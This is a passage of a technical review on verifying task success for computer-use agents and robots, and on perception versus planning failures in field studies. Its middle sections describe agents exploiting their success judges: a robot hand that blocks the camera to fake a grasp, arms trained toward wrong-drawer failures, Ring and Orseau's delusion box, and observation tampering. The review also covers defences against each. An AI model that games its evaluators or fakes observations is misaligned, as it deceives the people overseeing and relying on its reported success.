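Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, asked five older models to judge success from only the task and the final screenshot. GPT-4o agreed with the benchmark's own verdict on 91% of macOS tasks, 77% of Linux tasks and 71% of Windows tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89%, 79% and 75%, and the three open models did worse. These are plain accuracies, so they also depend on how many tasks the agents completed.

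The benchmark's verdict can be wrong, in which case a judge that correctly accepts a successful run is marked wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 10.7% of them the scoring script had missed a success, and in another 4.7% the task was broken.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had three people, rather than a script, label each of 1,019 runs, with senior reviewers settling disagreements. Of the 27 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5. On 284 difficult runs, many of which the labellers had disagreed about, Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7%, no better than always answering "failure". In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task.

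The judges in this test received the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Replacing some screenshots with others changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text lowered average accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 23% of the verdicts. Much of the text is real evidence, such as the exact words the agent typed into a form, but it also includes the agent's announcement that it has finished. A judge that relies on this announcement makes the same mistake as the delivery robot that believed it had delivered a parcel because it had issued the drop command.

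Combining judges helps little on either computer or robot tasks. A majority vote of three strong models scored about one point higher than the best single judge in Sun and colleagues' test and two points higher on FailBench.

A judge built on a stronger model may accept fewer failures but reject more successes. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the judge from the web benchmark WebVoyager. On 140 runs, the share of failures the judge accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. The benefit was clearer on another 106 runs, where the share of failures accepted fell from 60% to 28% and the share of successes rejected rose only from 12% to 18%.

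Rosset and colleagues then built their own judge around GPT-5.2. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It accepted 1% of failures on the 140 runs, which the team had used during development, and 8% on the others. It rejected a little under a third of successes on both. If a fifth of runs succeeded and the judge accepted 8% of failures, 68% of its "success" verdicts would be right. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 test on 1,302 web runs that Rosset and colleagues describe, found no judge whose "success" verdicts were right more than 70% of the time.

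Human labellers also mistake failures for successes. When they read the new judge's reasoning, they changed about a sixth of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

A judge can inspect the result of a task directly more easily on a computer than in a kitchen. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can open files, query databases and look around the interface after the agent has stopped. It can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a requirement has been met. With Gemini 3 Flash, this judge accepted 8% of failed runs on Android, 14% on a desktop and 5% in scientific software, compared with 15%, 28% and 25% when the same model judged in a single pass from the supplied observations.

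VeriCUA also gives no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, and the researchers count these as rejections, which helps limit false successes. On Android, a version that could only inspect the interface accepted no more failures than one that also read files. Reading files mainly let the judge confirm successes it would otherwise have left undecided.

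## What happens when an agent optimises against its own goal test

Engineers usually measure a detector's error rate on attempts chosen without regard to how the detector would judge them. That rate can be too low once the detector's verdicts influence what the robot does. A robot may retry until the test passes, learn from the verdicts during training, or choose actions by predicting the verdict. All three favour attempts that pass, including those that pass by mistake.

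### Retrying until the test passes

Take again the judge that accepts 85% of successes and 31% of failures, and a robot that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. Suppose the robot tries again after every rejection and the judge's errors are independent:

| Attempts allowed | Stops with the work done | Stops with the work undone | Never passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 33% | 48% | 20% |
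| 10 | 40% | 59% | 0.4% |

A correct rejection only leads to another attempt, but a wrong acceptance ends the task. With no limit on attempts, the chance of a false success is

(1 − p)e / (pa + (1 − p)e),

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, a is the share of successes the judge accepts and e is the share of failures it accepts. If the apple has rolled under the refrigerator, p is 0 and the formula gives 1 for any e above zero. Even a judge that accepts only 1% of failures has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100. A cap on retries, like the three that Pacaud and colleagues allowed, limits this, provided the robot then reports that it has failed.

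Retrying is less dangerous when the judge always gives the same verdict on the same scene. If it always rejects an apple beside the bowl, repeating the action that put the apple there won't produce a false success. But a sensible robot varies its movements after a failure, so it may produce a different scene that the judge wrongly accepts.

Selection also undermines a detector's stated confidence. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, discusses margins of error that engineers set using recordings with known outcomes. Such a margin is valid only if later attempts come from the same pool as those recordings. A robot that stops at the first attempt to pass changes the pool, because it filters attempts by the detector's own scores.

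### Training on the verdicts

Training repeats this selection over thousands of attempts and builds the result into the robot's policy, the learned rule that picks its movements. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In its method, a person watches two video clips of a simulated robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A program fits a reward function to these choices and trains the robot to maximise it. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the human evaluators, whose choices determined the reward function. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

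Vision-language models can now replace the evaluator, and robots exploit their mistakes too. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut, using only a model's "success" verdicts as rewards. The rewards rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often returned "success" when the arm had only picked up the nut. *RoboReward* (2026) reports scoring mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a monkey held above a towel instead of on it, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot pulled a drawer open as instructed.

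### The wrong drawer

Checking the true success rate would have shown that the nut was never in place, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which that check would not reveal the problem. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that were wrong-drawer failures, in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead, also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

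The explanation comes from a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal outcome of such training gives each attempt τ a new probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is the original probability, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. It doesn't have to outscore a real success. The table applies the formula with β = 0.5, an illustrative value, and treats all attempts with the same outcome as having the same score:

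| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Formula | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Fails and opens the upper drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Fails in another way | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Most of the original failures made little progress and scored low, so both of the higher-scoring outcomes grew at their expense.

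Robometer's accuracy also looked good before training. Its AUROC was 0.85 for telling successes from all failures, but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall score was high because easy failures outnumbered wrong-drawer ones. Robometer's developers also use it as a goal test, ending an attempt once its estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this test passed 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures.

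The problem also occurred on a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of attempts with the original policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record, with 120 attempts per condition. The 14-point difference between the two trained policies has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Wan and colleagues propose scoring a trained policy's attempts with a panel of judges that were not used in its training. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues also tested RoboReward-8B, which gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, 0.95. Adding it to a panel would probably not have exposed what the arm had learned from Robometer.

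### Correcting the detector

One countermeasure is to keep retraining the detector on whatever the policy does. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, train a classifier with images of the finished task as positive examples and states that the policy visits as negative ones. If each kind makes up half of the training data, the best possible classifier gives an image x the probability

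g(x) / (g(x) + π(x)),

where g(x) is how common the image is among the examples of the finished task and π(x) is how common it is among the policy's states. A policy that discovers a misleading scene returns to it often. The scene then fills the negative examples, and its score falls towards zero. Real successes also end up among the negatives, but they match the positive examples too, so their score settles near 0.5. In a 2019 follow-up, Singh and colleagues had the robot occasionally ask a person to label a scene that the classifier rated highly.

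This method works only if the misleading scene looks different from a real success. If a hand in front of the object produces the same image as a real grasp, retraining cannot separate the two, and a person labelling the image will be fooled as well. OpenAI's white lines helped because they changed what the image showed.

Gumbsch and colleagues changed their judge's instructions instead of training it. A second model used the judge's mistakes on a few demonstrations to rewrite the task description. For placing a can, the share of unfinished clips that the judge accepted fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of finished clips it accepted also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same clips that guided the rewriting, and those clips were taken from successful demonstrations, so they don't include the failures a policy might produce. Still, training worked better with the new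 wording. A physical robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written success test.

Some of the improved instructions no longer describe the scene. One refers to a blue stick as a "red stick", apparently because the model matches that phrase more closely to the stick's appearance beside the gripper. An operator who read the instruction to learn the robot's goal would look for the wrong object.

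Luo and colleagues offer a check that can be run before training. Engineers label a few hundred attempts by the original policy, then compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures might replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, seven of them in advance. In a red-cube stacking task, it predicted that the arm would learn to stack the wrong cube in only one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised wrong-cube failures from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

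Their repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the program uses the simulator to put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, then renders the images again for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if nothing happened. In the flagged stacking arrangement, wrong-cube failures disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator during training, but the benefit carried over to the physical arm, where policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, less than half the rate with the ordinary Robometer reward.

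### Can a planner set out to fool its detector?

A classical planner can't plan to fool its own goal test, because its model doesn't include the detector that checks whether the goal has been achieved. Suppose a robot's goal is in(apple, bowl), and it can tape a photograph of an apple in a bowl over its camera lens. In the planner's model, this action makes covered(lens) true and leaves in(apple, bowl) false, so it doesn't bring the plan closer to the goal. The robot may still stop because of a detector error, but it won't have planned to cause that error.

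A planner that works with probabilities does reason about observations, so it might seem able to choose the ones that flatter it. If its model is correct, it has nothing to gain on average. Let b be its belief that the goal G holds. After an observation o, the belief becomes

b(o) = P(o | G) b / P(o).

Weighting each possible result by its probability gives

Σ P(o) b(o) = b Σ P(o | G) = b,

because the probabilities of all the observations given G add up to one. The expected belief after looking is therefore the same as the belief before.

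The robot in the earlier example gives in(apple, bowl) a probability of 0.8, and its detector returns "true" for 80% of successes and 10% of failures. The detector has a 66% chance of returning "true", which would raise the belief to 0.97. A "false" would lower it to 0.47, so the expected belief after looking is still 0.8. Looking is worthwhile because it helps the robot decide whether to stop, but it doesn't make success more likely. Covering the lens wouldn't help with that decision, because the detector would then return "true" wherever the apple was, and a correct model would leave the belief at 0.8.

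Such a belief also guards against the false positives that become more likely when an agent repeats a test until it passes. Suppose the same robot checks an unchanged bowl and gets "false" three times, then "true". A program that reruns the detector until it returns "true" would stop there. If the detector's errors are independent, the correct belief is only 0.26, because the three earlier readings still count.

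### When the model of observation is wrong

Suppose the detector returns "true" in 30% of cases where the apple isn't in the bowl, while the robot's model assumes 10%. The detector then returns "true" 70% of the time overall, and just looking once raises the robot's average belief that the apple is in the bowl from 0.80 to 0.82. But the planner predicts its observations with the same faulty model, so it doesn't predict this increase and has no reason to seek it.

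The danger is greater if a program predicts observations with one model and interprets them with another. A learned simulator might correctly predict that the photograph over the lens will make the detector return "true", while the update rule still treats that reading as ordinary evidence and multiplies the odds by eight. A planner whose goal is a belief above 0.95 would then have a strong reason to cover the lens, because doing so would appear certain to raise the belief from 0.8 to 0.97.

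A milder version of this problem arises from a common shortcut, in which the planner assumes that it will always receive the most likely observation. Platt, Tedrake and colleagues use it in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*. In the example with the correct error rates, the most likely observation is "true", so the planner treats a 66% chance as a certainty and expects one look to bring its belief to 0.97. Hadfield-Menell, Groshev and colleagues make the same assumption in *Modular Task and Motion Planning in Belief Space* so that an ordinary classical planner can handle the problem. They write that successful plans then "generate goal-directed observations".

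Under this assumption, a planner may choose to look when it should have moved the apple further into the bowl. This usually wastes only a look, as long as the program updates its belief with the observation it actually receives and makes a new plan if the result is "false".

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a highly capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and its environment. A photograph taped over a camera lens is a crude example. The box applies a function d to each observation from the environment and passes the result to the agent, which chooses d as part of each action.

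One of their agents has a goal that depends only on its observations, and achieving it at step t is worth 2⁻ᵗ. If the agent can use the box to fake the required observations in k steps and needs n steps to produce them without it, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ. With k = 1 and n = 10, a probability of 0.2% is enough. An agent that maximises a reward signal also uses the box. Of the four learning agents they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use it constantly, because fake observations teach it nothing about the world. These arguments are about idealised agents, which may not be possible to build.

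Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining the goal over states of the world, as the agent models them, instead of over its observations. The agent first learns a model q from its history h, then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z),

where z ranges over the possible histories of the model's internal states. An agent like this would judge the plan to cover its lens by where the model places the apple afterwards, and a photograph doesn't move an apple.

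In Hibbard's worked example, three on-off variables follow a regular pattern with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of them and earns utility by matching the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would then miss the slips and match the hidden variable less often. The proof covers only this example. Hibbard also notes that in a world without slips, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe.

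*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives more general conditions for preventing this kind of tampering. Its example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. The proposed remedy bases the reward on the agent's beliefs and has the agent evaluate future plans with its current predictive model, so it has no incentive to corrupt the model it will use later. This prevents faked observations only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the observations at least sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Earlier, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed constraining the agent's actions through its beliefs, so that designers wouldn't have to list every forbidden trick.

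Explicit goal predicates already have the form that Hibbard recommends. The goal in(apple, bowl) refers to the apple in the planner's model, not the camera image. This is an advantage over a policy trained on a judge's verdicts, but it depends on the model, which is itself learned in many newer systems. Hibbard accepts that the description of a goal may match nothing in a learned model, but it could also match the wrong thing. Suppose the model contains a variable that was true in training whenever the apple was in the bowl, but that tracks whether the camera image shows an apple in a bowl. Covering the lens with a photograph of an apple in a bowl would make this variable true, and a planner with a goal over modelled states would choose to do it.

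In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures first. An agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. But a mistake that crude would probably show up in testing, whereas the variable that tracks the image would be right in every test with a clear lens. To find the error, an engineer would have to test the model on scenes where the image and the world disagree.

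## How often perception rather than planning is at fault

Engineers can measure how much perception errors lower a robot's success rate by giving it the true state of its surroundings, in place of what it perceives, and running the same tasks again. If the success rate rises, the substitution caused the difference, and nobody has to judge why each attempt failed. Merler and colleagues used an oracle planner this way in ViPlan. Field records cover real conditions, but they depend on somebody deciding what went wrong.

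### Two early measurements

Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *HomeRobot*, gave a simulated robot tasks such as moving a cup from a table to a sofa in an unfamiliar home. In one condition, the simulator correctly labelled every object in the robot's view. In the other, the labels came from DETIC, a learned detector that searches images for objects by name. The table follows the version of the robot that used learned skills throughout:

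| Stage reached | Correct labels | DETIC's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the object | 66.6% | 21.7% |
| Picks it up | 61.1% | 10.2% |
| Finds the destination | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Puts it down there, completing the task | 14.8% | 0.4% |

DETIC's errors made the robot fail 97% of the tasks that it could otherwise have completed. With correct labels it still failed 85% of the time, most often at the last step, after it had already found the destination. Fixing perception alone would have prevented only about one failure in seven, because the robot's other skills were weak.

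The learned skills had trained on correct labels, so unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop. But a version with hand-written navigation and placement, which had no such training, also fell, from 5.1% to 0.4%. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) reports that a team that later entered a competition based on the benchmark also found all of its skills much less successful when it switched from correct labels to DETIC.

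*OK-Robot* (2024) describes a physical robot that was tested in ten homes and succeeded in 58.5% of 171 attempts to pick up an object and drop it somewhere else. The developers sorted the failures by cause instead of giving the robot ground-truth information. The most common cause, in 9.3% of attempts, was that the robot's memory of the room returned the wrong object for the user's description. Unsuitable grasps (8.0%) and hardware trouble (7.5%) were the next most common.

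The robot had no task planner. Every attempt followed the same sequence of driving to the object, grasping it, driving to the destination and letting go, so a bad task plan could not have caused any of the failures. Some grasping failures also began with perception. For example, the depth camera captured an incomplete shape for a transparent object, and the robot then chose a poor grasp. Before the runs, the developers queried the memory and removed objects that it couldn't locate properly. If they left those objects out of the 171 attempts, the breakdown understates how often the memory failed.

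The same robot, OK-Robot, did much worse when people moved things. *DynaMem* (2024) reports a laboratory test with 30 requests in which people moved objects between rounds. The robot succeeded in 30% of attempts and failed in 53.3% because it couldn't find an object that had moved. Its map of the room was fixed after the first scan, so the share of failures due to perception depended on how often the room changed.

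### Newer substitutions

More recent systems fail less often, which makes the remaining failures easier to see. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) tests two learned controllers on moving objects. It runs each controller with its own estimates of the scene and again with a true observation from the simulator. *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (2026) makes a similar comparison for simulated grasping, where the robot must estimate an object's position and orientation before choosing how to hold it.

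| Task | Success with estimates | Success with true values | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects, FastWAM controller | 83.3% | 94.0% | 64% |
| Moving objects, ImageWAM controller | 78.7% | 93.7% | 70% |
| Choosing a grasp | 68.3% | 78.4% | 32% |
| HomeRobot's tasks, learned skills | 0.4% | 14.8% | 14% |

For moving objects, most of the loss came from errors in estimating velocity. Correcting only the velocity raised FastWAM's success rate to 92.3%, almost as high as with a fully correct observation. The developers deliberately used standard perception software without training it for the task, so a better-tuned system would probably have gained less from such corrections.

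The grasping study also tested a different planner with the same perception system. The new planner looked for a grasp that would work across many likely object positions, rather than relying on the single best estimate. Success rose from 68.3% to 75.0%, about two thirds of the way to the result with true positions. An engineer could therefore blame the original failures on either the inaccurate estimate or the planner that ignored the inaccuracy. RoVLaP also compensates for inaccurate perception by planning for several likely states at once.

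Giving a system the true state instead of its own perception doesn't always improve results. *Vision-TL-Action* (2026) compares a learned program that generates movements from images with one that receives the exact state. The goals are formulas in temporal logic, which can require conditions to hold in a particular order. On a robot arm, the version with images succeeded 67.5% of the time, 8.3 percentage points more than the version with the exact state (95% interval 1.6 to 15.4). In a maze, the two were nearly equal, at 96.4% and 96.9%. The version with the exact state still did better on tasks that had to follow a sequence. Substituting the true state therefore isolates the effect of perception errors only if the rest of the system can use that state well.

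Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, by starting with a true state and adding errors. *REAP* (2026) does this for a planner that rearranges cylinders on a table divided into cells. Whenever the observed state differed from the expected one, the planner could make one new plan:

| Disturbance | Share of replanned attempts that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Each cell has a 1% to 5% chance of being misread as full or empty | 91% to 100% |
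| Each grasp has a 2% to 10% chance of failing | 85% to 100% |
| Cylinders land about 2 mm from their intended positions | 55% to 60% |
| Cylinders land about 5 or 10 mm from their intended positions | 7% to 19% |

A misread cell did little harm because the next observation usually corrected it, while a badly placed cylinder stayed misplaced. These results are encouraging only for detectors whose errors are intermittent. If a vision-language model keeps mistaking the same radio for a book, each new plan starts from the same error.

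Even rare errors can ruin a plan if no later observation corrects them. *SkillWrapper* (2025) checks by hand how accurately a vision-language model classified the invented predicates on two physical robots. Accuracy was generally much higher than the resulting plans' success rate. One explanation the study gives is that a single wrong truth value can make a plan fail.

### A worse test for finished work

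Most substitution experiments give the robot correct facts about where things are. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Vinodh Sangeetha et al., 2026) also changed how the robot decided that a step was complete, which is much closer to testing a goal predicate.

The MPVI system combines a motion planner for driving with a vision-language-action model for handling objects. A language model divides the instruction into steps and gives each one a condition that should hold at the end, such as "the can is in the trash". The system uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to check from camera images whether the condition holds, and the robot starts the next step if the result is positive. The system runs this check only when the state of the gripper or arm suggests that a movement such as a pick or a place has just ended.

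The researchers scored each run by the share of the task's goal predicates that were true at the end. The simulator tested these predicates, and the robot never had access to them. The averages below cover 12 household tasks:

| Version | Goal predicates achieved |
|---|---|
| MPVI | 0.29 |
| MPVI with true object positions | 0.34 |
| MPVI with a completion check every ten seconds | 0.16 |
| The vision-language-action model alone | 0.14 |

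Using true object positions raised the score by 17%, and more than half of that gain came from one task, cooking hot dogs. Checking at fixed intervals lowered the score by 47%, which removed nearly all of MPVI's advantage over the learned controller alone. The robot sometimes left for the next location with a step undone, and at other times failed to recognise that it had finished and never handed control back to the motion planner.

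In one run, the robot was supposed to pick up a trash can. A scheduled check ran before the gripper had closed, but the can was visible from the head camera, and the model judged the step complete. With the usual trigger, the check ran after the gripper had closed on something, and the model examined the view from that gripper's wrist camera.

Frequent checks also make a false success more likely. If a model wrongly accepts an unfinished step in 5% of checks and its errors are independent, a two-minute step checked every ten seconds has a 46% chance of ending too early. MPVI's trigger reduces the number of checks and adds evidence from a second sensor.

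This experiment gives some of the most direct evidence that misjudged conditions can matter more than misplaced objects. It doesn't show how many failures the better check still caused, because the researchers made the check worse instead of replacing it with a perfect one. For many of the steps, they could have taken perfect verdicts from the simulator and measured how much the score rose.

### The effect of a strong planner

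Perception's share of failures grows as planning improves, even if perception stays the same. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that first explores a simulated home and records the facts it needs. A language model then plans from those facts, while a program rules out impossible actions and a search compares possible plans. They ran the agent with each of three sizes of the same vision-language model and attributed each failure to the earliest stage that prevented success.

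On the VirtualHome benchmark, 2.3% of attempts failed while the agent was acquiring facts, and none failed later. On ALFWorld, which demands more searching and more careful identification of objects, 4.5% failed while the agent was acquiring facts and 1.0% failed later. These rates work out to about 32 of the 36 failures across both benchmarks beginning with a missing or incorrect fact. In a typical case, the agent never recorded a fork because it blended into the tabletop.

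In the same study, weakening the planner greatly reduced success. With the largest model and the same recorded facts, the full planner solved 95.5% of the ALFWorld tasks. When the model wrote a plan without the program or the search, it solved 15.4%. Perception caused most of the full system's failures because the planner made almost no mistakes.

*OntoPlan* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a system that translates instructions into formal goals and plans using a stored description of the scene. The system failed 17 of 150 tasks. It produced no plan for one of these, and every plan it produced ran without violating a precondition. The failures came from errors in interpreting the instruction or linking it to the scene, and in two of them the formal goal omitted part of what the user asked for. Removing the planning tool, however, lowered the success rate by 57 percentage points.

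These results suggest that when a robot has a correct model of its actions and a capable symbolic planner, most of its remaining failures come from wrong facts or wrongly translated goals. Giving the robot correct facts may rescue only a small share of its attempts if its planner or physical skills are weak.

### Early field robots and the Sentry submarine

The first surveys of robot failures mainly recorded broken or badly designed machines. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) collected 44 examples from 13 studies of ground robots for urban search and rescue or military use. Robots typically ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. The most common physical sources of failure were the control system and the effectors, the parts that act on the world, such as wheels, tracks and grippers. Limited wireless range and bandwidth were also frequent problems.

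Carlson and the robotics researcher Robin Murphy developed this work into a classification published in 2005. It separates human errors from physical failures and divides the physical ones by subsystem, such as effector, sensor or power supply. A flooded or disconnected camera fits easily into this scheme, but a working camera whose software identifies the wrong cup is harder to place. The low number of recorded perception errors is therefore weak evidence of how often such robots misjudged a condition, especially if a person was watching the video and making the decisions.

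A much larger record comes from Sentry, an underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea without a crew. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed the reports that its operators write after each dive. The reports cover about 5,400 hours of operation:

| Outcome | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
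| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission failed | 24 | 5.4% |

Departures from the plan were common, but only one in eight ended the mission. Sometimes the vehicle's own software recovered, and sometimes the operators stepped in.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, read the reports and assigned each failure event to hardware, software, the environment or human error. They fully agreed on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers resolved the rest by hand. Hardware was the most common cause but did not account for a majority.

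None of the four categories is perception. If Sentry misjudges its position, the cause might be classed as hardware because a sensor flooded, as software because a duplicate process blocked the sensor's data, or as the environment because a current pushed the vehicle off course. All three can put the same false fact into the vehicle's stored state. The categories help people decide what to repair, but they don't show how often the vehicle acted on a false belief.

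### Thirty interventions near Munich

Tests of driverless cars often do have a category for perception. Developers record disengagements, in which a safety driver or remote operator unexpectedly takes control from the driving software. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a test vehicle with open-source software for 236 kilometres on a suburban route near Munich. They recorded 30 disengagements in 26 rides:

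| Main cause | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | The software lost track of an object 8 times and misread a traffic light 4 times |
| Planning | 8 | The car got stuck behind parked vehicles 6 times and failed to allow for hidden traffic twice |
| Human | 6 | The driver intervened unnecessarily |
| Hardware | 3 | The computer lost its connection to the vehicle |
| Localization | 1 | The estimated position drifted by about two metres |

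Perception accounts for 12 of the 30 events (40%) and planning for 8 (26.7%). With so few events, the 95% intervals are roughly 25% to 58% for perception and 14% to 44% for planning, so they overlap widely. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

The perception errors are clearly errors of fact. In one case, the software lost track of a bus ahead of the car, and the planner accelerated towards it as if the road were empty. In three of the traffic-light errors, the software classified a red light as green or off. The car passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement, but the few errors still caused more than a tenth of all interventions.

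The boundary between the two main causes is less clear. In one of the two cases of hidden traffic, an oncoming car had been behind a bus. Seegert and colleagues classified both cases as planning failures because the software's output was correct for what the sensors could detect. Another researcher might have counted late detection as a perception failure.

The six deadlocks raise the same difficulty. The planner couldn't distinguish a parked vehicle from one waiting in a queue, and the correct action depended on which it was. In a symbolic planner, parked(vehicle) would be a fluent, and it would need a detector. Seegert and colleagues suggest hazard lights, brake lights and people near the vehicle as possible evidence. If a missing detector counts as a perception failure, the total for perception rises from 12 to 18, or to 20 with the hidden traffic, and the total for planning falls to zero.

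The selection of rides also affected the count, because the researchers excluded two further rides on which they knew the laser-based object detection wasn't working. That makes sense in a test of the normal system, but it leaves out some perception failures. A single expert classified all the events, so there is no measure of how often a second expert would have agreed.

### California's reports

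Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements. Companies file thousands of these reports each year, but they describe the causes in their own words. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 for the US Department of Transportation.

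Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution. Just 542 of the descriptions, about 4%, were distinct, because companies used the same phrases repeatedly. The researchers sorted these descriptions into seven categories and counted how many reports used each one:

| Category | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what other road users will do | 19% | 31% | 24% |
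| Planning | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| Hardware, software and other system faults | 11% | 24% | 17% |
| Perception | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| Control | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| Localization | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Planning's share fell by more than two thirds in one year, and perception's nearly halved. These changes partly reflect which companies were testing and how they described events. Apple submitted 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Based on the published shares, Apple must have filed about 97% of the reports in the prediction category. Without Apple, that category would shrink from 24% of reports to about 2%.

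Whether prediction belongs with perception or planning is also debatable. A car that wrongly predicts that another driver will yield has a false belief about the future, though it may have detected the other car perfectly. Perception and localization make up 26% of the combined reports, and adding prediction brings the total to 50%.

Other studies of California's reports drew the boundaries differently. Khan and colleagues summarise two of them, and Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, provide another:

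| Years of reports | Perception | Planning | Important limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2018 | 21% | 35% | The researchers excluded 96% of the disengagements, mostly because two companies had described them too uniformly |
| 2018 to 2022 | 10% | 17% | Another 39% have no cause except "operator takeover" |
| 2021 | 50% | 43% | The first figure also covers maps, localization and prediction |

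The share attributed to perception therefore ranges from 10% to 50% within the same state's records. Most of this variation comes from differences in which categories researchers used and which reports they kept, so averaging the figures would not give a better estimate.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) cautions that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The department has proposed replacing them with measures including hard braking, traffic violations, immobilised vehicles and system failures that affect driving. These would give a clearer account of road safety, but they still wouldn't directly record which conditions the software had judged true.

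### One cause for each failure

Most of these records assign a failure to one main cause, but a single attempt can contain several faults. For example, if a robot needs both perception and planning to succeed, and each works in 40% of attempts independently of the other, the robot succeeds in 16% of attempts. Only perception fails in 24%, only planning fails in 24%, and both fail in 36%.

An investigator who always names the earliest fault will blame perception whenever perception and planning both fail. The investigator then blames perception for 60 of every 84 failures, or 71%, even though the two parts are equally unreliable. One who always names the last fault would blame planning for the same 71%. The bias is smaller when failures are rare. If each part works 95% of the time, an investigator who names the earliest fault blames perception for 51% of failures.

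Albinhassan and colleagues use the earliest-fault rule, but their agent fails so rarely that the rule probably distorts their result only slightly. The distortion would be much larger for a robot like HomeRobot's, which often has trouble seeing an object and also has trouble putting it down. Replacing each part's output with the truth, first separately and then together, would show how the faults interact. *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark for household robots that work with partners, allows such comparisons because it includes privileged versions of both perception and physical skills.

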